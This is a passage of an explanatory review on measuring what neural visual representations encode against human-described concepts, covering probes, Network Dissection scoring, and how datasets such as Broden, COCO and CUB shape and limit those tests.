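# Measuring what neural visual representations encode with human-described concepts

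## What it means to test a visual representation against human concepts

A neural network for vision turns an image into long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from the last list. People describe the same image in words such as "dog," "brown" and "on grass." Testing a visual representation against human concepts means measuring how closely the numbers and the words correspond. This matters in practice because, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues note in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), hospitals and makers of self-driving cars increasingly build on such networks, and their users often need to know what a network is responding to.

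Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace this work to informal studies from around 2014, in which researchers visualised what activated parts of a network and found that some parts responded to recognisable objects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, measured this match with a method called Network Dissection, which scores single features of a network against a large set of labelled images.

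### From an image to a representation

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. The first layer of a network combines the values of neighbouring pixels into new numbers, the next layer combines those, and so on. The numbers produced at a given layer are the representation of the image at that layer. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) describes a representation as a function $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a vector $f(x)$ of $D$ real numbers. For ViT-B, a widely used network, $D$ is 768. What the representation encodes depends heavily on the layer. In the first layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, Zhou and colleagues counted 36 features for colours and 2 for objects. In the fifth layer, they counted 12 for colours and 114 for objects.

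Many networks also preserve information about location. A convolutional network computes each feature at every position of a coarse grid, producing a small map per feature. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (196 in most of the models that Colin and colleagues studied) and carries a vector for each patch through all its layers. It also carries one extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. To get a single number per image, some researchers take the average or the peak over all positions. Others keep the grid and compare it with labels region by region.

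A unit is any single number read off the representation, such as a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network, or a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function that maps the input to a single number as a unit. Sparse autoencoders are a newer source of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that a latent responds to only one. Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 7,680 latents, 38 of them active at a time, on ViT-B-sized models.

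A cluster, by contrast, uses the whole vector. The usual method, k-means, places $K$ centres among the representations of a set of images, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Images in the same cluster have similar representations, whatever makes them similar. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) uses both units and clusters to obtain groups of images. A cluster is already a group, and a unit gives one when we keep the images that activate it above a chosen threshold.

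What the numbers encode depends on training. In supervised training, people label every image beforehand, and the network adjusts until its outputs match the labels. The standard collection, ImageNet, has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised training uses no labels. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a study of marine species recognition, describes how the self-supervised model DINOv2 learned from 142 million images to give consistent representations to differently altered views of the same image. Other methods, summarised in *SIGMA* (2026), hide some patches of an image and train the network to reconstruct them from the visible ones. Image-text models such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, learn to score how well a text fits an image.

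A supervised network is trained on categories that people chose, so a unit that matches "dog" is not very surprising if "dog" was one of them. In a self-supervised network, the match has to come from the images and the training task. The task also affects which concepts the units match. One of the early self-supervised networks that Zhou and colleagues examined had learned to colour in grey photographs, and it developed almost no units for colour because its input had no colour.

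### Activation vectors and concept vectors

Researchers compare features with words by running a fixed set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example with six animal pictures and an imaginary unit that responds to pets.

| Image | "Pets" unit | dog | cat | pet | animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
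| 3. dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. bear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. monkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. flamingo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column under the unit is its activation vector $a_k$. Entry $i$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $x_i$, so $[a_k]_i = f_k(x_i)$. Each column to the right of it is a concept vector $c_t$, whose entry $i$ is the probability that concept $t$ is present in the image: $[c_t]_i = P(t \mid x_i)$. In practice, activations are graded and become ones and zeros only after a cut-off is applied, such as one that sets the top 5% to 1 and the rest to 0. Concept entries can also be fractions, such as 0.67 when two of three people see a dog in a blurry picture.

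The concept vector can also take more work to obtain than the activation vector. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that computing the activation vector only requires running the images through the network, whereas the concept vector may require a person to judge every image.

How well one column predicts the other depends on the direction. The unit is active on three images, two of which show dogs, so activity correctly predicts "dog" two times in three. In the other direction, the unit is active on both dog images, so "dog" correctly predicts activity every time. For "animal", the fractions are three out of three and three out of six. A researcher who looked only at the active images would accept "animal" as a description of this unit, while one who looked only at the images with the concept would accept "dog".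 Statisticians call the two fractions precision and recall, and which is which depends on whether the unit or the concept is treated as the truth.

Pearson correlation accounts for both directions at once and works on graded values. In the table, it is 1 for "pet", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because all the entries in that column are identical. The correlation also depends on the probing dataset, even when the unit and the concepts stay the same. If we add six pictures of furniture on which the unit stays at zero, "animal" gets a score of 0.58 and "dog" rises to 0.77.

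### Five questions about one feature

Researchers have used this kind of data to study at least five different questions, and an answer to one is easy to mistake for an answer to another.

One test is whether a simple classifier can decode a concept from the representation. The standard tool is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, collect $f(x)$ for many labelled images, and fit weights so that $w \cdot f(x) + b$ is positive where the concept is present and negative where it is absent. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new images. The classifier must be simple because a representation cannot contain any information about dogs that wasn't already in the pixels. Laina and colleagues observe that, with no limit on the decoder, the best possible probe would take the raw image as its input. A linear probe therefore measures whether a concept is easy to decode, meaning that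 a single hyperplane separates the images that have it from those that don't. Because the probe uses all $D$ numbers at once, its success is not evidence that any single unit matches the concept.

A probe can also predict features from concepts. This reverse probe takes all the labels of an image together (dog, brown, grass, outdoors) and predicts which cluster the image's representation falls in. If it predicts well, the labels can account for how the network groups images.

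Linear probes and reverse probes can disagree. Laina and colleagues imagine shapes that are red or blue, square or round, and a representation that places the four combinations in four separate clusters. If the clusters sit at the corners of a square, with the two red ones diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate squares from circles but not red from blue. In their example, the linear probe scores 100% for shape and 50% for colour, which is chance. The reverse probe succeeds because colour and shape together identify the cluster. The opposite case is easy to construct. If one direction out of 768 cleanly encodes "dog", but the clusters follow lighting or camera angle, which nobody labelled, the linear probe succeeds and the reverse probe fails.

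Both kinds of probe can identify only the concepts in their label sets. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as a concept missing from theirs, so a unit that detected it would have been counted as matching no concept. People can judge whether a group of images is coherent without a label set. The 2020 study by Laina and colleagues measures learnability, which is how accurately people recognise new members of an image group after seeing examples. Groups formed by self-supervised networks often made sense to the participants, even when they agreed poorly with ImageNet's classes.

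The same study also measures describability, which is how accurately people recognise members of the group from a short text description alone. Someone may learn to spot a certain kind of glare from a handful of pictures and still have no phrase for it. Colin and colleagues similarly distinguished between locating where a feature is active in a new image and describing what it stands for. People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other for a single feature, but average scores on the two were correlated across their six models (0.84). Participants' confidence that they had understood a feature was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last on locating and second to last on how well the descriptions fitted the images.

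Correlation with labels cannot show whether the network uses the feature. The activation vector depends only on the layers up to the unit, so every score in the table above would stay the same if somebody deleted the later layers or trained new ones for a different task. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore separate explanations of what activates a unit from explanations of how the unit affects the output, and limit their framework to the former. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point about language models that observation establishes only association, so a claim about effects needs an intervention, such as switching a component off.

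Claims that a network "represents" something range from weak to strong. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, places "a correlated signal can be extracted" at the weak end and "editing the signal steers the model" at the strong end. It gives the example of a misleading probe that is meant to locate whichever object the robot should pick up. If that object was a red mug in all of the probe's training data, the probe may have learned only to find red mugs.

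Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both what can be decoded from a vision transformer that counts black shapes and what the network uses to produce its answer. They ran it on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed. Then, at a chosen layer, they copied the vector at the remaining object's position from the two-object run into the one-object run. One would expect no change, since that object is in both images. In the middle layers, however, the copied vector changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes recovered the count only poorly from object vectors at that depth. In the final layers, probes read the count from object vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors had no effect on the answer. The experiment shows that mismatches between decoding and use occur in both directions, but its 20 pairs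 of artificial images and single small network don't show how common they are.

In the studies that Hu and colleagues review, a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for the task, but manipulating some units with a clear meaning does change the output.

### Why accuracy leaves these questions open

Researchers usually judge a self-supervised representation by fitting a linear classifier for the ImageNet classes on top of it. High accuracy shows that those classes can be decoded, but it doesn't directly show whether concepts such as stripes, wheels or wood are encoded, what any unit or cluster responds to, or whether a person could make sense of the representation.

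Accuracy could still be a useful proxy if better networks reliably had more nameable features, but the evidence is mixed. Among networks from 2017 and earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that representations with more object-detecting units tended to classify better. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well people could locate or describe features. That result is weak evidence because, with only six models, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.8 to be significant. A direct comparison is more informative. DINOv2 and SigLIP, another image-text model, match CLIP in accuracy, but their features score about 8 points lower when people try to point to them.

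Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that holds accuracy fixed. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, in a version trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation $Q$, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. For example, if one unit responds to dogs and another to grass, rotating them by 45 degrees produces one unit that responds to dogs plus grass and another that responds to the difference. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by applying $Q^\top$ first, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. The researchers also retrained the upper layers of a similar network on the rotated and original representations, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

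The rotation would not have changed most of the other measurements. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the original layer gives the same output as one with weights $Qw$ on the rotated layer, because $w \cdot f(x) = (Qw) \cdot (Qf(x))$, so every concept remains as decodable as before. Rotation also preserves the distances between representations, so k-means can find the same clusters and a reverse probe can predict them equally well. Only the match between concepts and single units gets worse. A layer can therefore encode a concept in a way that linear probes can decode, even if no single unit represents it.

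## Where concept labels come from and how they limit a test

The concept vectors described in the previous section depend on people to choose a list of words and decide which ones apply to each image. Most researchers who test networks do neither themselves. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) that researchers have chosen probing datasets almost entirely based on which ones already have concept labels. The most common choice is a collection called Broden.

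### Broden

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", from five older datasets. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, reports that Broden has 63,305 images. Broden's concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Source of the labels | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
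| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | computer program | 59,250 |

These counts add up to 1,376, more than the 1,197 concepts Bau and colleagues test units against, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.

The source datasets used different words for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped position words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel of black fur labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part gets the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

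In Broden, objects, parts and materials are outlined, so a researcher can check whether a unit is active in the right place. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program assigned the colour labels, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. The number of examples varies widely between concepts, so a score for a rare concept can depend on only a few images. When *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) dropped every Broden concept with fewer than 1,000 examples, only about 200 concepts remained.

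*Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) reworked Broden into a dataset of 57,095 images with fewer, more distinct concepts. The original is still widely used in research on concept-based explanations, according to *CE-FAM* (2025).

### One expert or many workers

ADE20K supplies all of Broden's scenes and many of its objects and parts. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single expert annotator outlined and named the objects, and many of their parts, in about 25,000 images. The annotator had no fixed list of labels and added a word to the dictionary whenever something new turned up. By the end there were 3,169 labels, and a new kind of object still appeared about once every 300 outlines.

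Six months later, the same annotator labelled 61 of the images again. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Imprecise outlines accounted for 5.7% of pixels, name changes (such as "car" to "truck") for 6.0%, and objects outlined in only one round for 5.9%. Most of the name changes were in a few images, and in the median image they affected only 0.3% of pixels.

Other people agreed with the expert far less. Two outside annotators with labelling experience redid 20 images, and their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. Most of the better annotator's disagreements came from leaving objects unlabelled. A missing object affects a concept test more than a sloppy outline does, because the concept vector then has a 0 for an image that does show the concept. Relying on one expert avoids much of this, but it means every network is measured against one person's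 vocabulary and habits.

The makers of COCO took the opposite approach. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects, the work of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The work had three steps:

1. Eight workers per image tagged the kinds of object they saw, going through 11 broad groups such as "animal" before choosing "dog" or "cat". This took about 20,000 hours, or roughly 27 seconds per worker and image.
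2. Eight workers per image marked every instance of each tagged category, which took about 10,000 hours.
3. One worker drew each outline, and three to five others checked it. Drawing took over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 80 seconds each. At a wage of $12 an hour, that would be 26 cents per outline.

The whole project took over 70,000 hours.

In the first step of COCO's labeling, a tag counted if any of the eight workers gave it, since later steps could remove a wrong tag but were unlikely to recover a missed object. If each worker has a 50% chance of noticing an object, all eight miss it with probability $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$. This assumes workers miss objects independently, which is doubtful for tiny or ambiguous objects. When seven of the COCO researchers did the tagging, they often disagreed about whether an object was present, because the image was unclear or they understood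 the category differently.

COCO's outlines vary too. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) cites an overlap between annotators (the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover) of about 80% for COCO, compared with 90% for its own video frames. But when five VISOR annotators were given the same list of 1,422 objects, they disagreed about whether the object was present in 13% of cases. *LVIS* (2019) had experts redraw objects from several datasets, and its published outlines matched the experts' more closely than those of COCO and ADE20K did.

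### Bird attributes and the majority vote

Attributes such as "curved beak" need finer judgments than object names. The standard source of attribute labels is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took 312 attributes from a website for identifying birds and grouped them under 28 questions, such as belly colour, which has 15 possible answers. Mechanical Turk workers had to answer about 330,000 questions, 28 for each image. Wah and colleagues published the average time for marking a body part, but no time or cost for labelling an attribute. *COCO Attributes*, a similar project, covers about 200 attributes and 180,000 objects. Checking every attribute for every object would take 36 million judgments, or 720,000 tasks of 50 images each.

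Wah and colleagues warn that attributes are more open to error and subjectivity than species names. Five workers marked each body part in an image, but only one answered the attribute questions, rating their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a belly that some workers call red and others rufous, a reddish brown.

That paper, which studies networks that predict concepts and then use them to predict the class, also introduced the usual remedy. It replaces each bird's own labels with the majority for its species. If workers marked "black wings" on 35 of a species' 60 photographs, all 60 get a 1, and if they marked it on only 25, all 60 get a 0. The paper then keeps only the attributes that at least ten species have, which leaves 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that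 the majority vote improves performance but can make a model less fair. The practice continues, for example in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

A majority vote cancels out random errors, but it also erases real differences between males and females and marks features as present when the photograph doesn't show them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the resulting species-level labels agree with the original ones on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain about raised this to 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, because most birds lack most attributes and two sets of labels will often both mark an attribute as absent.

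More importantly, the majority vote changes what a test measures. All images of a species now have identical labels, so a network that recognises the species can get every attribute right without detecting any of them. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and checked whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, it was near the right part 80% of the time for head attributes but only 18% of the time for body attributes. For body attributes, the patch was often on the head instead, which is enough to identify the species. When they trained the model on the original labels, the patch was near the right part 59% of the time for head attributes and 46% for body attributes, although the figures remained low for tails (8%) and legs (4%).

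They also trained classifiers to name the species from the original attribute labels alone, and the best one reached 37.5% accuracy. Reported accuracies for common concept-based models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may come from visual detail that yes-or-no labels leave out, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence that a model relies on the labelled attributes. Tests of single units have the same problem. A unit that responds to the general look of crows will correlate with the labels "black wings", "black belly" and "black beak", even in photographs that hide the wings.

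Caltech, which distributes CUB, warns that some of the dataset's images are also in ImageNet, so a network may have trained on the same pictures that researchers later use to probe it.

### Letting people choose the words

Lin and colleagues chose COCO's object categories before labelling began. They collected 272 candidates from existing datasets, lists of common words, and objects named by children aged four to eight, and then voted on them. They left out anything without clear boundaries, such as sky and grass. The 2014 release also lacks outlines for 11 of the 91 chosen categories, including shoes, which were too numerous, and windows and doors, which were too ambiguous.

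Pont-Tuset, Gygli and Ferrari (2019), in *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations*, had 124 people click on every object in 15,100 images and type whatever word came to mind. Software corrected the spelling, matched each word to a dictionary of physical objects, and used other people's words to settle ambiguous cases. If one person types "bun" and another types "food" at the same spot, "bun" probably means bread rather than a hairstyle. This produced 4,020 classes. One person named 7.5 classes per image on average, while five people together named 19.7, so an object's absence from one annotator's list is weak evidence that it is absent from the image.

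The researchers also measured how well a shorter list would represent what people had named:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{clicks that fall under a listed class}}{\text{all clicks}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{clicks whose exact class is listed}}{\text{clicks that fall under a listed class}}$$

Suppose people clicked on 40 things they called "dog", 20 they called "chihuahua" and 40 they called "lamp". The list {dog} has a coverage of 60%, because it includes the chihuahuas, and a specificity of 67%, because 40 of those 60 clicks use the exact word. The list {animal, lamp} covers all 100 clicks, but its specificity is 40%, because only the lamp clicks use a word on the list. With the second list, a researcher could not tell a chihuahua detector from a dog detector.

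*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 2021) introduces SECA, a method in which people choose the concept words after the model has run. For each image, SECA computes a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Crowd workers draw boxes around the highlighted things and type a word for each thing ("cross") and for its properties ("blue"). Software then groups similar words, so that "tooth" and "teeth" count as one concept. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per concept, like the table of pet pictures in the previous section, except that its columns come from the workers' words.

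SECA then measures how strongly each column is associated with the predicted classes, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. When a concept is either present or absent and there are two classes, V is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between concept and class. If workers named "light" in 120 of 150 pictures classified as ambulances and in 30 of 150 classified as vans, V is 0.6.

To check the method, Balayn and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one test, they stamped the date on pictures of women and the date and time on pictures of men, so that a classifier could tell them apart by the time alone. "Hour" and "minute" had the strongest association, with a V of 0.93. In another test with planted text, "coat" showed a weak association (0.19) because coats were next to the text in the pictures. The researchers did the annotation themselves in these tests, so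 the results don't show how well the method works with crowd workers.

In a separate experiment, three crowd workers completed each ten-image task, taking 28 minutes each on average. About 300 images, or 42 hours of work, were enough to recover nearly all the concepts with a V above 0.2 that the researchers had found with 400 images. At the finest level of detail, only 48% of the crowd's concepts matched the researchers' own, and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. Much of the gap came from wording, such as "oyster" where the researchers had written "shellfish". The crowd was sometimes more precise, distinguishing dorsal from caudal fins where the researchers had written only "fin".

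SECA has an open vocabulary, but workers can only name what the saliency map highlights. The map also doesn't show which property of a region the classifier uses. If it highlights an orange stripe, the classifier may be using the colour, the shape or both. Balayn and colleagues tested SECA on tasks with two or three classes. The method explains a classifier's decisions, not what individual units respond to.

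### The same network with different labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the concept labels used to produce it. With each of three methods, they explained the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using the ADE20K part of Broden (19,733 images) and once using the Pascal part (10,103 images).

The first method uses a logistic regression that favours short explanations to predict the network's output from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20K dataset, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", dog was among the top concepts only with Pascal.

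The second method, Network Dissection, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels when it used ADE20K than when it used Pascal. For example, it labeled unit 239 "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Other units got related labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Few of the 60 large differences can be explained by a unit responding to two unrelated things, because the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's threshold on the other.

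The third method, TCAV, trains a linear probe for each concept and treats its weights as the concept's direction in the representation. For 32 concepts, the probes worked well on both datasets, with average AUCs of 92% and 88% (50% is chance). But the directions learned from the two datasets for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The two probes might still agree on new images, since many directions can separate the same images in a high-dimensional space. However, TCAV uses the direction to explain the network, so its explanations can change with the dataset.

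Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is that the datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but in only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), the preprint of the same study, adds that Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's tend to show the whole room. The researchers recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) showed that deliberately corrupting the probing images could change every object, part, scene and material label that Network Dissection gave to the units of one network, although colour and texture labels were more robust.

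### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bedroom by its bed" assumes that beds are easier for the network to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear probe for each concept on ResNet18 features. They call the result "learnability", which here refers to learning by a classifier, not a person.

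They measured it with average precision, which is high when the images that show the concept get the highest scores. Precision depends on how common a concept is, so they adjusted all scores to the same frequency. If a probe finds a share $R$ of the images with a concept and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the others, its precision at frequency $\pi$ is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

With $R = 0.5$ and $F = 0.01$, that is 87% for a concept in 12% of images but only 12% for a concept in one in 365 images.

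After the adjustment, the median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. In each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five concepts that mattered most in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from toilet (39.9%) to screen door (9.6%). Some cases did fit the assumption, such as "pasture" (19.2%), which the explanation tied to "cow" (63.7%).

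This is good evidence that many such explanations pick up correlations instead of the steps the network takes, but weaker evidence about what the network encodes. A probe can fail because the labels are scarce or wrong, even if the representation contains the information. A Broden concept may have only ten images, while the scene classifier had trained on thousands per scene, and CUB's attribute labels are noisy.

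Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead train a probe for every attribute and treat its score as the upper limit for what single latents could achieve with the same labels. On CUB, the latents scored well below that limit, so noisy labels alone cannot explain their low scores.

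### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a study with 125 Mechanical Turk participants, each of whom saw ten images. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts each image showed, and the interface used their answers to compute a score for each of four scenes. They then guessed which scene the network had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

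| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest from a participant's answers was the network's prediction. Participants recognised fewer of the concepts as the list grew and spent less time on each (about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 with 32). The concepts helped little compared with the example images, and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

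The researchers conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. That number comes mainly from a second part of the study, in which participants saw the accuracy of explanations of different lengths and chose the one they preferred. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and performance had already dropped at 16, so 32 is not a measured limit on how many concepts people can handle. It also applies only to the concepts a person has to read, since a program can compare a unit with a thousand concepts and show the three best matches.

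Some later benchmarks have kept long concept lists. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* still uses the 112 bird attributes. It also has a version with 22, but this is to test how models cope when concepts are missing.

### A concept that nobody labelled

A unit cannot match a concept that is missing from the labels, as with the corner of a room in the previous section. Bau and colleagues evaluated AlexNet units for which people had written a description that other raters accepted. They asked new raters whether the description and Network Dissection's label each fitted the image regions that activated the unit most. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 91% of the descriptions and 71% of the labels. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the descriptions but only 37% of the labels. People could name what most of these first-layer units responded to, but Broden has too few labels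 for simple colours and textures.

A missing word can also produce a wrong label instead of a low score. One unit in the fourth layer was labeled "crosswalk", though a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Crosswalks do have horizontal lines, but someone who read only the label would expect the unit to ignore blinds and staircases.

Errors in the labels lower scores as well. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 20 images out of 100 that show a dog, but the annotator missed 6 of the dogs and wrongly marked 4 other images as showing one. The labels are 90% correct, but their correlation with the unit's activity is only 0.68, even though the unit detects dogs perfectly. Klotz and colleagues note that the annotations limit their own scores in the same way. Their latents matched COCO's concepts better than CUB's, which they attribute to COCO's shorter list of broad, clearly distinct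 categories. A comparison between networks is therefore only fair if both are tested against the same labels.

Labels predicted by classifiers or image-text models make a longer list of concepts practical, but a researcher still has to decide which concepts to include. When a unit scores low on every concept, the list may lack the right one, the labels may be wrong, or the unit may not respond to anything people would recognise. The score is low in all three cases, so someone has to look at the images that activate the unit to tell which one applies.

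## Matching single units to concepts and scoring the match

Given images with concept labels, the most direct test is to find the concept that best matches each unit. Network Dissection matches units to concepts by location. A unit that detects dogs should be active where the dogs are, so Bau and colleagues score every unit on how well its activity outlines each concept in the Broden images.

### From activation maps to labels

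A unit in a convolutional network produces a small map for each image, with one activation per position. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the map has 13 by 13 positions. Network Dissection compares these maps with the outlines in four steps:

1. For each unit $k$, collect the activations at every position in every image and find the value $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Each unit gets its own threshold because some units produce larger numbers than others.
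2. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the unit's mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, using intersection over union (IoU).

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

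The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. Without this rule, a unit that detects wood would lose points on images where nobody labelled the materials.

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, a concept covers 10,000 pixels, and the two masks share 600 pixels. The union is 14,400 pixels, so the IoU is 0.042. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit would qualify, even though only 12% of its active area is on the concept. Many units score much higher. The examples on their project page range from 0.058 to 0.293, and the highest score is for a train detector in a ResNet. Changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

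Scores are low partly because of the first step. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel is on the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the cut-off of 0.04. A unit active at random positions would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005 with any concept. The cut-off is eight times that, although each unit has 1,197 chances to pass it by luck.

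The activation threshold therefore affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues found that thresholds stricter than 0.5% missed some objects, while looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours. In their example, a loose threshold makes "brown" the best label for both a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses.

A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but its label is the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of distinct concepts among its units' labels, so ten units labeled "dog" add one to the count.

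### Comparing networks

Zhou and colleagues counted the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of five kinds of network. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street requires detecting several objects.

The ranking favours large layers, as the researchers acknowledge. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer, compared with AlexNet's 256. When they tripled AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units, the number of unique detectors rose clearly, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little, so width may not fully explain ResNet's lead. VGG had the most unique detectors as a share of all units.

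The training task also affected which detectors a network developed. The 12 self-supervised networks in the study had many texture detectors but few object detectors, far fewer than the supervised networks had. A network trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame did develop some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic sounds. A ResNet-18 trained to caption COCO images developed many object detectors. The self-supervised networks all date from 2017 or earlier, and all but one used AlexNet's design or a close variant, so the result may not hold for newer models such as DINOv2.

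Differences between networks are unlikely to be just noise from training, because AlexNets that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly switches units off, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

A unit's label can change even when the visual pattern it responds to stays similar. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. One unit's concept changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The unit may have responded to a white, streaky pattern both before and after the further training, and its label may have depended on what usually has that pattern in the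 training images.

### Checking the labels with raters

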